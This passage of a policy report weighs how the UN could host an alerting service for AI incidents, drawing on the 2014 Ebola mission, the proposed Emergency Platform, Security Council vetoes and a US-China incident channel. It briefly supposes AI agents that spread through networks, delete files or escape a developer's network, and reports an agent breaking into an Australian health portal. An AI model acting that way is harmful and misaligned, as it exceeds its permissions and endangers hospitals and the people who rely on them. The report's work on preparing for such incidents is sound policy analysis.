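UN organizations also disagreed about the kind of crisis they faced. WHO at first saw a health crisis, while other agencies saw a much broader emergency but did not take charge because they lacked medical expertise. In August, the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together the heads of the largest aid organizations, left WHO in the lead. An AI emergency could easily cause the same disagreement. If a faulty model disrupted hospitals and banks, WHO, the ITU and the Secretariat's technology office could each reasonably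 claim responsibility for part of the problem and leave the rest to others.

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed David Nabarro as a senior coordinator in August and Anthony Banbury as crisis manager in September. Nine days later, he announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER).

| Date | Event | Days since the first official report |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2014 | WHO publishes Guinea's report of the outbreak | 0 |
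| 8 August | WHO declares an international emergency | 138 |
| 8 September | Ban activates the UN's emergency response mechanism | 169 |
| 17 September | Ban announces UNMEER in a letter to governments | 178 |
| 18 September | Security Council adopts resolution 2177 | 179 |
| 19 September | General Assembly adopts resolution 69/1 | 180 |
| 22 September | Deadline for advance teams to reach Ghana and the three affected countries | 183 |
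| 31 July 2015 | UNMEER closes | 495 |

### Why approval took two days

In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014), Ban told the Assembly and the Security Council that he had already decided to establish a mission, rather than asking governments to design one, and that details of its cost would follow. He also promised to disband it once Ebola no longer posed a grave threat, and governments are more willing to accept a new body when they know it will end.

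The next day, the Security Council held what NextBillion's *UN announces mission to combat Ebola* (2014) describes as its first emergency meeting on a public health crisis. The Council's resolution 2177 declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security, and more than 130 states co-sponsored it. Few governments would have wanted to delay UNMEER after such a vote, although the Council did not create the mission.

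The UN General Assembly's *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014), resolution 69/1, has only three operative paragraphs. In them, the Assembly "welcomes the intention" of the Secretary-General, asks him to carry it out promptly and report back, and calls on everyone to help. Delegates adopted the resolution unanimously without first sending it to a committee, where negotiations on a new office usually take weeks.

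Funding came afterwards. The Assembly's budget rules allow a Secretary-General to commit limited sums for unforeseen peace and security work before the Assembly approves a budget. In October, the Assembly authorized about $50 million for the mission through the end of the year. Ban also set up a trust fund for donations.

Much of what UNMEER needed was already in the region. It could rely on the UN peacekeeping mission in Liberia, the UN's country offices and a World Food Programme depot in Accra, Ghana, where UNMEER had its headquarters. Peacekeeping missions lent it staff, vehicles and aircraft. Recruiting people from outside the UN was much harder. Banbury, who became the mission's first head, wrote in The New York Times in 2016 that the UN took 213 days on average to recruit someone. He had broken the rules to hire an anthropologist who could explain local burial customs, because traditional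 burials were spreading the disease.

An AI mission would depend on outside experts far more than UNMEER did, because the UN can charter helicopters but has no reserve of people who can work out why an AI agent has started deleting files. The UN would have to sign agreements with the AI safety institutes before a crisis, or it might still be recruiting analysts when the crisis ended.

UNMEER also had the consent of the countries concerned: the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had written to Ban asking for help. In an AI emergency, the countries with the injured patients might ask for help while the country with the developer refused. A mission could then help hospitals switch to manual procedures, but it could not enter the developer's offices or read its logs. Approval might also take longer if the developer's home government argued that the matter was internal.

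### Whether the mission worked

UNMEER had two main targets, known as "70-70-60". Within 60 days of 1 October, responders were to isolate and treat 70 percent of Ebola patients and bury 70 percent of the dead safely. Both figures were to reach 100 percent by 1 January 2015.

On 1 December, WHO announced that Guinea and Liberia had met both 70 percent targets, while Sierra Leone had met only the burial target. But WHO figures released a few days earlier showed Liberia isolating 23 percent of reported cases and Sierra Leone 40 percent. Those figures were partly out of date, and nobody knew how many cases went unreported. I would therefore treat the announcement as evidence of rapid progress rather than proof that responders had reached exactly 70 percent. Responders missed the 100 percent targets.

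The epidemic shrank while UNMEER existed. The three countries reported close to a thousand new cases a week at the peak in autumn 2014, and fewer than ten a week when the mission closed. By the end of the outbreak, more than 28,000 people had caught the disease and more than 11,000 had died.

The gap between projected and reported cases cannot be credited to UNMEER alone. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by mid-January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for underreporting. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone together had reported about 21,000 by then. But the projection assumed no further efforts to stop the disease, so the difference includes the work of local health workers, charities, foreign troops and families who changed how they buried their relatives. In Liberia, cases began to fall at about the time UNMEER was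 still setting up its offices, and nine of the eleven treatment centers the United States built there never treated an Ebola patient.

UNMEER cost $50 million, a small sum compared with the wider response, which the UN estimated in September 2014 would cost nearly $1 billion for six months. Nobody can calculate how many cases UNMEER prevented, because nobody knows what the other responders would have done without it.

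#### The reviews

WHO's Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, chaired by the former Oxfam chief Barbara Stocking, reported in July 2015. It found unjustifiable delays in declaring the emergency and concluded that WHO lacked the capacity and culture for emergency operations. The panel credited UNMEER with gaining political attention and money, but thought the mission had coordinated less well with the existing aid system. It advised against setting up a full UN mission in future health emergencies.

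The Secretary-General's high-level panel, chaired by the former Tanzanian president Jakaya Kikwete, reported in early 2016. It called for a clear line of command for serious outbreaks, from the head of WHO to the Secretary-General, so that everyone would know in advance who was in charge and the UN would not have to invent a structure during the crisis. A third panel, run by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, complained that UNMEER had bypassed OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, and made it less clear who was responsible.

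Lupel and Snyder defend the decision to create UNMEER, arguing that nobody else could have led the whole response because WHO does not report to the Secretary-General, the humanitarian system lacked medical expertise and the UN's new watch room in New York was too small. They think UNMEER gave the response direction, brought in supplies and encouraged donors. They admit that it was too centralized at first, had trouble finding staff and neglected women's groups and affected communities.

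Their defense calls for some caution because they wrote for the International Peace Institute, a research organization that had just conducted the UN's official study of UNMEER with the Secretary-General's office, which had created the mission. The claim about donors is also hard to test, because President Obama announced a large American deployment the day before Ban's letter. Still, the point about command is persuasive. In August 2014, several organizations could each do part of the work, but none could direct the others, and the arrangement the critics preferred did not yet exist.

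### How the UN responded to Ebola in 2026

When the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026, the UN responded through existing structures instead of creating a new mission. On 9 June, the Inter-Agency Standing Committee activated a "System-Wide Scale-Up", a standing procedure that commits the large aid organizations to a joint response. In July, UN relief chief Fletcher (2026) announced in *UN Relief Chief Calls for Urgent Support to Contain Ebola* that the UN had sent a senior Ebola coordinator and released up to $60 million from its emergency fund.

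That was 25 days after the outbreak became public, compared with six months in 2014. Peacekeepers already deployed could act even faster. They opened a mobile base near Nyankunde a day after young people vandalized the Ebola treatment center there, according to Global Issues' *After an Ebola centre was attacked, peacekeepers moved in next door* (2026).

The results so far are nevertheless worse. *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (allAfrica, 2026), a joint statement by the organizations involved, reports more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in six months, compared with about 5,500 cases at the same stage in 2014. Responders are safely burying almost 90 percent of the people whose deaths are registered, well above UNMEER's first target, yet the outbreak is still expanding. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths occur outside treatment centers, so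 responders are finding many patients too late.

War, funding cuts and a different species of the virus make this a poor comparison of the two methods, but it does suggest that an early start is only part of the solution. It would be unwise to judge an AI alerting function only by how many governments it reached within an hour, since those governments might not know what to do with the message.

### What UNMEER can teach about alerts

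The UN acted fast on Ebola once Ban had decided, and some people cite UNMEER as proof that it can do so in an emergency. But the earlier work of noticing the outbreak and raising the alarm had gone badly. In September 2014, Ban wrote that the UN needed to examine whether its early identification systems should be improved and how they could lead to quicker action.

The delay was harmful because cases were doubling about every three weeks, according to Ban's letter. At that rate, they would nearly quadruple in the 40 days between WHO's declaration and his announcement. Speeding up the Assembly's vote by a few days would have helped far less than acting on the warnings of June.

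An AI desk could make the same mistake. Médecins Sans Frontières had warned WHO, which had a duty system and the power to declare an emergency, but it lacked an official willing to act on uncertain evidence at the risk of offending governments. This is another reason to give an AI duty officer a published threshold for acting.

UNMEER is much better evidence for the last step, escalation. Suppose an AI agent spreads through company networks in forty countries and keeps returning after technicians remove it. The alerting unit could send the first warning but could not keep advising forty governments for a month. A Secretary-General could announce a temporary mission by letter, borrow staff from across the UN and ask the General Assembly to approve the mission afterwards. If agreements with the safety institutes were already in place, the first outside experts might start within days, and most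 could work from home.

### The emergency platform

After Covid-19, Guterres wanted the UN to have a crisis response that it did not have to invent each time. In *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 plan for reforming the UN, he proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN organizations, development banks, companies and scientists. It would have no permanent staff or building. The plan also mentioned contact points, extra staff for emergencies and regular exercises, all of which an AI alerting function would need.

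At first, the platform was to be "triggered automatically" by any sufficiently large crisis. In the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), Guterres instead proposed that the Assembly give the Secretary-General standing authority to decide when to convene a platform, without a new vote each time. The Secretary-General would first consult the president of the Assembly, the affected governments, relevant international organizations and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council.

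He would also weigh how severe the crisis was, how many people and countries it had reached, how many sectors it involved, and whether an existing body could handle it. There would be no numerical threshold. The crisis would have to be a "complex global shock", meaning an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's population and has further effects in several sectors. Guterres gave Covid-19 and the 2022 rise in the cost of living as examples.

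Once the Secretary-General had decided to convene an emergency platform, UN organizations would lend experts from a prepared list, under agreements they had already signed. These experts would form a task team, collect data and write a strategy, while the Secretary-General persuaded governments and companies to make specific commitments. Existing budgets would cover the first costs. Each platform would have an end date, which the Secretary-General could extend, and he would report regularly to the Assembly.

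#### The objections

*Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) reports that most governments liked the general idea of an emergency platform, and that the main critics were China and the G77, a large group of developing countries. Some feared that a platform would become a way to interfere in their affairs. Others suspected that a crisis would count as "global" only when it hurt rich countries. They could point to debt crises, which had done great damage in poorer countries without prompting a comparable response.

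Guterres and his critics also disagreed about the trigger. He preferred judgment to numbers, which he thought could mislead, while they wanted fixed measures that would leave less room for politics. For AI, a published list of triggering events would protect an official who had to warn about a powerful country's company, but no list will include every kind of failure.

Some critics said that the platform would duplicate existing bodies, or that the Secretary-General already had the authority he was asking for. Others thought he would need an amendment to the Charter. The claim that he already had the authority looks fairly strong, because in April 2022 Guterres convened a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance without a platform, and the Assembly welcomed it the following month. The advantage of a platform would have been that the agreements, lists of experts and exercises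 existed before the crisis. Critics also noted that the platform came with no new money.

#### What survived in the Pact

Governments negotiated the proposal during 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future, which they adopted that September. Hoffman traces the proposal through the drafts, and the final version is in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*.

| Version | What the Secretary-General would do | Notable change |
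|---|---|---|
| Guterres's proposal, March 2023 | Convene a platform under standing authority | |
| Zero draft, January 2024 | Write protocols and convene a platform | Governments "encourage" him but grant no standing authority |
| Revision 1, May | Convene "emergency platforms" and write protocols | A separate temporary platform for each crisis |
| Revision 2, July | Write protocols in consultation with governments | No direct request to convene; adds national consent |
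| Revision 3, August | Present protocols for governments to consider | War alone does not qualify |
| Pact for the Future, September | Consider ways to strengthen the UN's response | No mention of platforms or protocols in this request |

Hoffman, who supports the idea, was confident shortly before the summit that governments would agree to some kind of mechanism. They agreed only that the Secretary-General should "consider approaches" within his existing authority, in consultation with them and without duplicating the work of other UN bodies. The last draft in the table came less than four weeks before the Pact, which shows that a proposal to the UN can lose most of its content very late in the negotiations. Supporters of an AI alerting function should consider this risk before putting everything into one large package.

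Little has happened in public since. By mid-2025, the Secretary-General's office had set up an internal task team and written a short paper that defined the main terms and mapped existing mechanisms. The office planned to consult governments in the last quarter of that year. The UN does not appear to have published any protocols. IISD (2026) reported that when governments took stock of the Pact in July 2026, they looked to its 2028 review to turn its 56 actions into measurable results.

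### Could an AI emergency activate it?

No emergency platform currently exists, but the question still matters because a Secretary-General could convene a similar group on his own authority and would probably use similar criteria.

The emergency platform was for disruptive events. A particular AI disaster could have qualified, but the spread of the technology over many years would not. Guterres's list of possible shocks did not name AI, but it included large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace and unforeseen "black swan" events. Anwarul Chowdhury, a former UN under-secretary-general, went too far when he argued in IPS's *Does Artificial Intelligence Need a Regulatory UN Watchdog?* (2023) that AI was "undoubtedly" one of the crises the platform was meant for.

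His four factors would exclude most of the incidents an alerting desk would handle. The model that recommends dangerous drug doses has harmed patients in two countries and one sector, so the case would be left to health ministries. The theft of a powerful model would be even less likely to qualify, since on the first day nobody has been hurt and no bank has closed. Yet it is one of the events that Gomez and colleagues want developers to report immediately.

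A self-spreading AI agent that shut down hospitals, banks and ports in forty countries would very likely meet the first three factors. It would also meet the fourth, since no existing body could handle it. But the factors measure harm that has already spread, and by then governments would know something was wrong without the UN telling them. An alert is most useful before the harm spreads.

The consultations would also take time. For an AI incident, the "relevant national authorities" would almost certainly include the United States or China, and either country's president could ask for a few more days to investigate. The Secretary-General would have no legal duty to wait, but would need that government's help to reach the developer.

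The two arrangements could still work together. The alerting unit could send its warning first and give the Secretary-General its assessment. If the incident kept spreading, he could convene governments, the developer and the safety institutes while the unit continued to watch for new cases. The unit's records would help him show that he was responding to evidence rather than pressure from one country.

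Action 54(a) is broad enough to allow preparation for this. The Secretary-General's office could add a short AI annex to its work on global shocks, with a list of experts, draft agreements for borrowing them and a rule on who contacts the developer. It could then test these in an exercise with willing governments. None of this needs a new resolution, but governments expect to be consulted, and some would check whether the plan revived the abandoned platform under another name.

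In his last speech to the General Assembly, in September 2026, Guterres asked the countries that lead in AI to share information about emerging safety risks (Slodkowski, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*, 2026). In November, he repeated his call for a common risk framework to the Security Council (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Such a framework could take years to negotiate, and Guterres will not be in office to see it through, but his successor could order a list of experts in January.

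## Security Council politics and the consent of the leading AI states

A UN host could send an AI alert without the Security Council's approval. Forcing a government to hand over the facts behind an alert would require a Council decision, which the United States or China could veto. Most of the companies that hold those facts are in these two countries. China has asked the Council for emergency arrangements on AI. The United States rejects UN governance of AI and prefers to exchange warnings with China directly.

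### What the Council could block

Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council's attention any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. He needs nobody's permission, and the Council's rules require its president to call a meeting. Nine of the fifteen members can then put the matter on the agenda. The permanent members cannot veto procedural votes like this one, but they can veto decisions on what to do.

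Before it gives binding orders, the Council must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that governments have barely worked out what the term means for AI. The Council's founders had in mind conflicts in which members could tell who was responsible, but the source of an AI-enabled attack may stay in dispute for months. The Council can still find a threat when nobody is to blame, as it did in resolution 2177 on the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Agreement could be harder to reach on AI, because the company that made the system may be based in a permanent member, which can veto the finding.

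| Action | Who decides | Can one permanent member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and check a notification | The host's staff | No |
| Send an alert to governments | The host | No |
| Bring a case to the Council under Article 99 | The Secretary-General | No |
| Put the case on the Council's agenda | Nine Council members | No |
| Issue a statement by the Council's president | All fifteen members, by consensus | Yes, as can any other member |
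| Order a state to disclose logs or shut down a system | Nine Council members, with no veto | Yes |
| Call an emergency session of the General Assembly | Nine Council members or a majority of UN members | No |

The Security Council's permanent members therefore cannot veto any part of the warning service, or a meeting between the Secretary-General, the affected governments and the developer if they agree to attend.

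On 6 December 2023, António Guterres used Article 99 to warn the Security Council of a humanitarian catastrophe in Gaza. Two days later, 13 members voted for a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire, Britain abstained and the United States vetoed it. On 12 December, the General Assembly voted 153 to 10 in an emergency session to make the same demand, but the fighting continued.

A 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace allows the General Assembly to meet within 24 hours when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting. Since 2022, the Assembly has also held a debate after every veto. In an AI emergency, it could ask a government to disclose what it knew about a stolen model and put any refusal on record. That would embarrass the government but would not force the developer to release any of its logs.

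Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which obliges all states to prevent terrorism, including through "early warning to other States by exchange of information". A similar resolution on AI would immediately give the alerting function the legal power it lacks, without a treaty. But the agreement on resolution 1373 followed thousands of deaths, and it would be unwise to plan on similar agreement about AI before a comparable disaster.

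In the meantime, the host should keep its alerts separate from the Council. A letter under Article 99 is a public sign that the Secretary-General sees a possible threat to peace, and the country where the model was built will take it as an accusation. If governments came to expect such a letter after every serious alert, the United States and China would have a reason to oppose the alert itself. The duty officer should send the warning first, and the Secretary-General should decide separately whether to bring the case to the Council.

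### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council first met formally on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the second formal meeting in December 2024. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, also lists informal meetings, including one in December 2023 on AI and disinformation.

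In September 2025, South Korea's president chaired an open debate in which members differed over whether to govern AI centrally or through national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The discussion ranged from cyberattacks to autonomous weapons. A service to alert governments to particular incidents was not a main theme of any of these meetings.

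France's foreign minister presided over the briefing of 23 September 2026. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Panel. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents, common testing standards and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices.

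A developer and a permanent member had thus both asked for something like an alerting function, though neither said who should run it. Amodei's support would help any host, but it is less clear that the industry wants its reports to go to the UN. Chesterman and Hall noted in July that Altman's proposal for governing advanced AI, which centers on an American-led forum, did not mention the UN.

The Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution on AI at any of these meetings. The closest it has come is a presidential statement from October 2024 on scientific developments in general, in which it promised to consider them more systematically. Even statements can be hard to agree on, and before the Council marked the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, members reportedly had tense talks over the wording on new technology in a statement on terrorism, according to Global Issues' *Ambassadors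 mark 9/11 with counter-terrorism push on AI and drones* (2026).

Latvia made technology the theme of its Security Council presidency in November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reports that the country's ambassador said the Council did not intend to write global AI rules, which she described as the General Assembly's task. Latvia and Greece also created an informal expert group on emerging threats. An alerting unit could give such a group technical briefings, which would partly answer the NYU Center's complaint that the Council has no regular access to AI expertise. But members should not use the group to approve alerts. The NYU Center sees no agreement among the permanent members even on a dedicated Council body for AI, and they would be no more likely to agree on an urgent alert about a particular company.

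### What governments have said and how they voted

The United States made its clearest statement about the UN's role on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members. Its delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, she wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

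The Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to a Russian nominee who, its delegate said, helped manage a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

The United States objected to the Panel even though its members have no regulatory powers and can only write non-binding reports. An alerting desk that could only send warnings might therefore still look like overreach to Washington, even if most diplomats thought it modest. President Trump has since rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he repeated his opposition to global rules at a summit in Shenzhen in November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety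 Coordination*, 2026). But Washington proposed a notification system to Beijing, so it evidently accepts the idea of reporting incidents to a foreign government. So far, it has refused to accept a UN role in governing AI.

China has consistently supported a UN role and emphasized help for developing countries. After the February vote, its delegate urged the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. In an action plan published at the same time, China called for sharing information on AI safety threats and developing emergency responses. Such an organization could in theory run an alerting desk, but it would start without universal membership. American officials would hardly trust a desk in Shanghai to warn them about a Chinese model, and Chinese authorities might not let it do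 so.

The European Union and its members welcomed the Panel and stressed that its legitimacy depended on scientific independence. The G77 wanted international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI, and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

Russia voted for the Panel's members and then proposed its own resolution, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) describes a 13-point text that opposes the monopolization of AI by a few companies and states and seeks wider access for developing countries. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (42 in Russian accounts), according to the UN's count in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*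 (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

An alerting desk needs money, and decisions on the UN budget need two-thirds of the members who vote yes or no, so a proposal for one could fail even with a majority behind it. In the two votes, the Panel's members received 98 percent of the yes-or-no votes, while Russia's draft received 58 percent. With 57 members against it, the draft would have needed 35 more votes in favor to reach two-thirds. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that produced the Panel, and a similar pair of sponsors would serve an alerting desk much better than a major power would. The resolution should also leave out the dispute over access to technology, which Russia's deputy ambassador said was the main Western objection to his country's draft.

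CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) explains that the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments on priorities for AI governance. Earlier drafts called for a firmer outcome, first an Assembly resolution and then a declaration, but governments would accept only "common understandings". Supporters of incident notification could use the consultations to try to get it listed as a priority, which would at least show who opposed it.

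### The American-Chinese incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed to China a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After a summit in Washington later that week, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). The announcement did not specify which incidents would count, how soon either side would have to report one or what the other could do with the information.

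VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes specialists on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that a threat to nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree on a threshold.

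Neither country has finished the first task. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadline for telling a regulator. A federal task force on AI is designing ways to report incidents, but it has no regulatory power. The main federal center for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American companies released 59 notable models in 2025 and British companies released one. China's government has wide authority over companies, but it divides AI oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no central safety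 institute.

Progress since September has been slow. In November, shortly before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent was still describing a direct channel for alerts as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, and the United States had tightened its limits on advanced chips three days earlier (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. It is not publicly known whether anyone has sent a message through the channel.

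Even a working channel would leave large gaps. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government health portals, an incident that involved no Chinese victim or damage. A faulty American model in Kenyan hospitals would not threaten the national security of either power. If the two governments exchanged a report about a danger to other countries, they might keep it secret to protect the channel. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well they protect sensitive information.

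The greater risk to a universal alert is political. Once the United States and China have a direct channel to each other, they may see little reason to help pay for a service used mainly by other countries. American diplomats could also cite the channel as proof that the UN is unnecessary.

Still, the bilateral channel could make a UN service easier to build. To use it, each country has to require its companies to report, decide what counts as serious and put someone on call, which are the three things a UN host would most need countries to do. Nuclear safety offers an encouraging precedent. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of an accident that could set off a nuclear weapon. Both later joined the 1986 convention that covers civilian accidents, which expressly allows its members to make bilateral arrangements alongside it.

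Governments could apply the same division to AI. The two countries would exchange secrets about weapons, intelligence and stolen code directly with each other. If an incident could also harm civilians elsewhere, the country that reported it would send the UN host a short notice with the product, the warning signs and the advice, but none of the secrets. Neither country has offered to do this. It would be a small concession, and other governments could reasonably ask for it in return for supporting the bilateral talks.

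### How far universal membership helps

A UN host with 193 members could depend on two of them for much of its most important information. According to The National's account of the Panel's preliminary report, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, and companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Supporters of a UN host say, correctly, that only the UN can give every government a warning and a voice in the rules, but these points are about who receives an alert, not who supplies the information.

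How much this matters depends on the incident. If a model starts giving patients the wrong doses, doctors will see the results, and any health ministry can notify the host. If an AI agent attacks computers abroad, the victims can report what it did even if they do not know where it came from. In both cases, universal membership helps the host gather information as well as distribute it, because the host can connect reports from countries that rarely talk to each other. But without American or Chinese cooperation, the host would have almost no information about stolen models or systems that escape inside a developer's own network, including some incidents that Gomez and colleagues would have developers report immediately.

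Chesterman and Hall argue that the two powers should not be able to block the whole process at the start, and that the central problem is private control of the technology rather than rivalry between states. This is convincing for setting standards or training regulators, since a coalition of other governments can write a good testing standard without Washington. But the coalition could not use that standard to find out that someone had stolen a model in California the night before.

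The coalition could depend less on the leading AI states by getting reports directly from companies. An American developer could notify a UN host voluntarily, and Amodei has told the Council he wants an international reporting mechanism. But the developer would probably ask its own government first, especially if the incident involved export controls or a federal contract, and a president who regards UN involvement as a globalist scheme might well advise against it. Other governments have more leverage as customers. When they buy AI systems for hospitals or power grids, their contracts could require the supplier to notify the UN host of serious faults. This would work without a treaty, but it would not cover a model the company had never sold.

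Universal membership also makes an alert harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda, which is more valuable after recent disputes between the United States and China. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and China called the charge groundless. However, the host would have to earn a reputation for fairness case by case, and it would look biased if most of the notifications it received were about one country's models, even if its staff were fair.

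Legitimacy is therefore a reason to have a UN host send the messages, but the host might still have little to send about the most serious cases. Supporters should say so openly, or governments may neglect their own monitoring.

### The military exclusion

The General Assembly limited the Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military matters, and Russia's draft also excludes military uses. An alerting function would very likely start with the same limit, because the countries with the most advanced military AI would otherwise block it. Governments already discuss military AI elsewhere in the Assembly, and the United States and China agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

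The military exclusion is easy to apply in a meeting, where the chair can rule a subject out of order. A duty desk, like the Panel, might not know at first whether an army was behind an attack. Soldiers and hospitals may also use the same commercial model, so a fault in it can be both a military and a civilian problem. If the host had to drop a case whenever it might involve armed forces, any government could stop an embarrassing alert by saying the system was military.

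Governments could avoid this by defining the exclusion by what the host may ask for. Its staff would have no right to request information about weapons or military networks and would not try to establish which armed force was responsible for an incident. They could still warn of harm to civilians whatever its source, much as a health authority can report poisoned water without saying who poisoned it. After an attack on a power grid, the host would issue an alert describing what had happened and how to isolate the affected equipment, and would leave the question of blame to the Council.

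This rule would not cover an accident that stayed inside a military system, such as a failure in software that tracks incoming missiles. Guterres told the Council in November that connecting AI to nuclear command and control was a recipe for disaster, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Cần lập rào chắn an toàn cho AI*. No nuclear power would report such a failure to a desk that sends messages to 193 governments, and it would be dangerous for the desk to guess. In the minutes after a failure, a direct line between the governments concerned works better.

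## How long new UN bodies take to create and what speeds them up

A small alerting unit inside ODET could probably send its first checked alert one to two and a half years after a formal proposal. A new treaty agency would need at least four years. These estimates are based on how long governments took to create earlier bodies, which ranged from five days for the 2014 Ebola mission to eleven years for a scientific panel on biodiversity. In the quickest cases, governments had few questions left to settle when they voted.

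### Seven creations and one failure

The table gives three dates for each body: when an official body or a government formally proposed it, when governments adopted the text that created it, and when it started work. The start of work means the first report for a scientific body, the opening day for an office, and entry into force for a convention.

| Body | First formal proposal | Founding decision | First working output | Proposal to decision | Decision to output |
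|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNMEER | 17 September 2014 | 19 September 2014 | Advance teams due, 22 September 2014 | 2 days | 3 days |
| ODET | 22 September 2024 | 24 December 2024 | Opening, 1 January 2025 | 3 months | 8 days |
| 1986 nuclear notification convention | 5 May 1986 | 26 September 1986 | Entry into force, 27 October 1986 | 5 months | 1 month |
| AI Panel | December 2023 | 26 August 2025 | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 | 20 months | 10 months |
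| UN Women | November 2006 | 2 July 2010 | Opening, 1 January 2011 | 44 months | 6 months |
| IAEA | 8 December 1953 | 23 October 1956 | First safety manual, 1958 | 34 months | 1 to 2 years |
| Biodiversity panel (IPBES) | January 2005 | 21 April 2012 | First assessments, February 2016 | 87 months | 46 months |
| Biological weapons inspectorate | September 1994 | None | None; talks collapsed in July 2001 | 82 months without a decision | None |

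The measured time to create a body depends heavily on the starting date chosen. ODET took about three months from the Global Digital Compact, but five and a half years from the 2019 report that suggested a technology envoy. The count for the Panel starts at the Advisory Body's interim report, nine months before governments agreed to create the Panel.

UN Women, the UN's organization for gender equality, merged four existing offices, so it had staff from its first day. Governments still argued over the proposal for 44 months, partly because it was part of a wider reform of the UN's development work that many developing countries distrusted. IPBES, which assesses research on nature for governments, took longer. Its future members discussed whether they needed it for more than five years, agreed in June 2010 that they did, and took almost two more years to settle its rules.

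### The AI Panel's 647 days

The Panel delivered its first assessment 647 days after governments agreed in the Compact, on 22 September 2024, to create a panel. The Panel needed only the last 120 of those days to produce it. António Guterres said the Panel had delivered the assessment "in record time", according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), which is fair if the time is counted from the Panel's first meeting.

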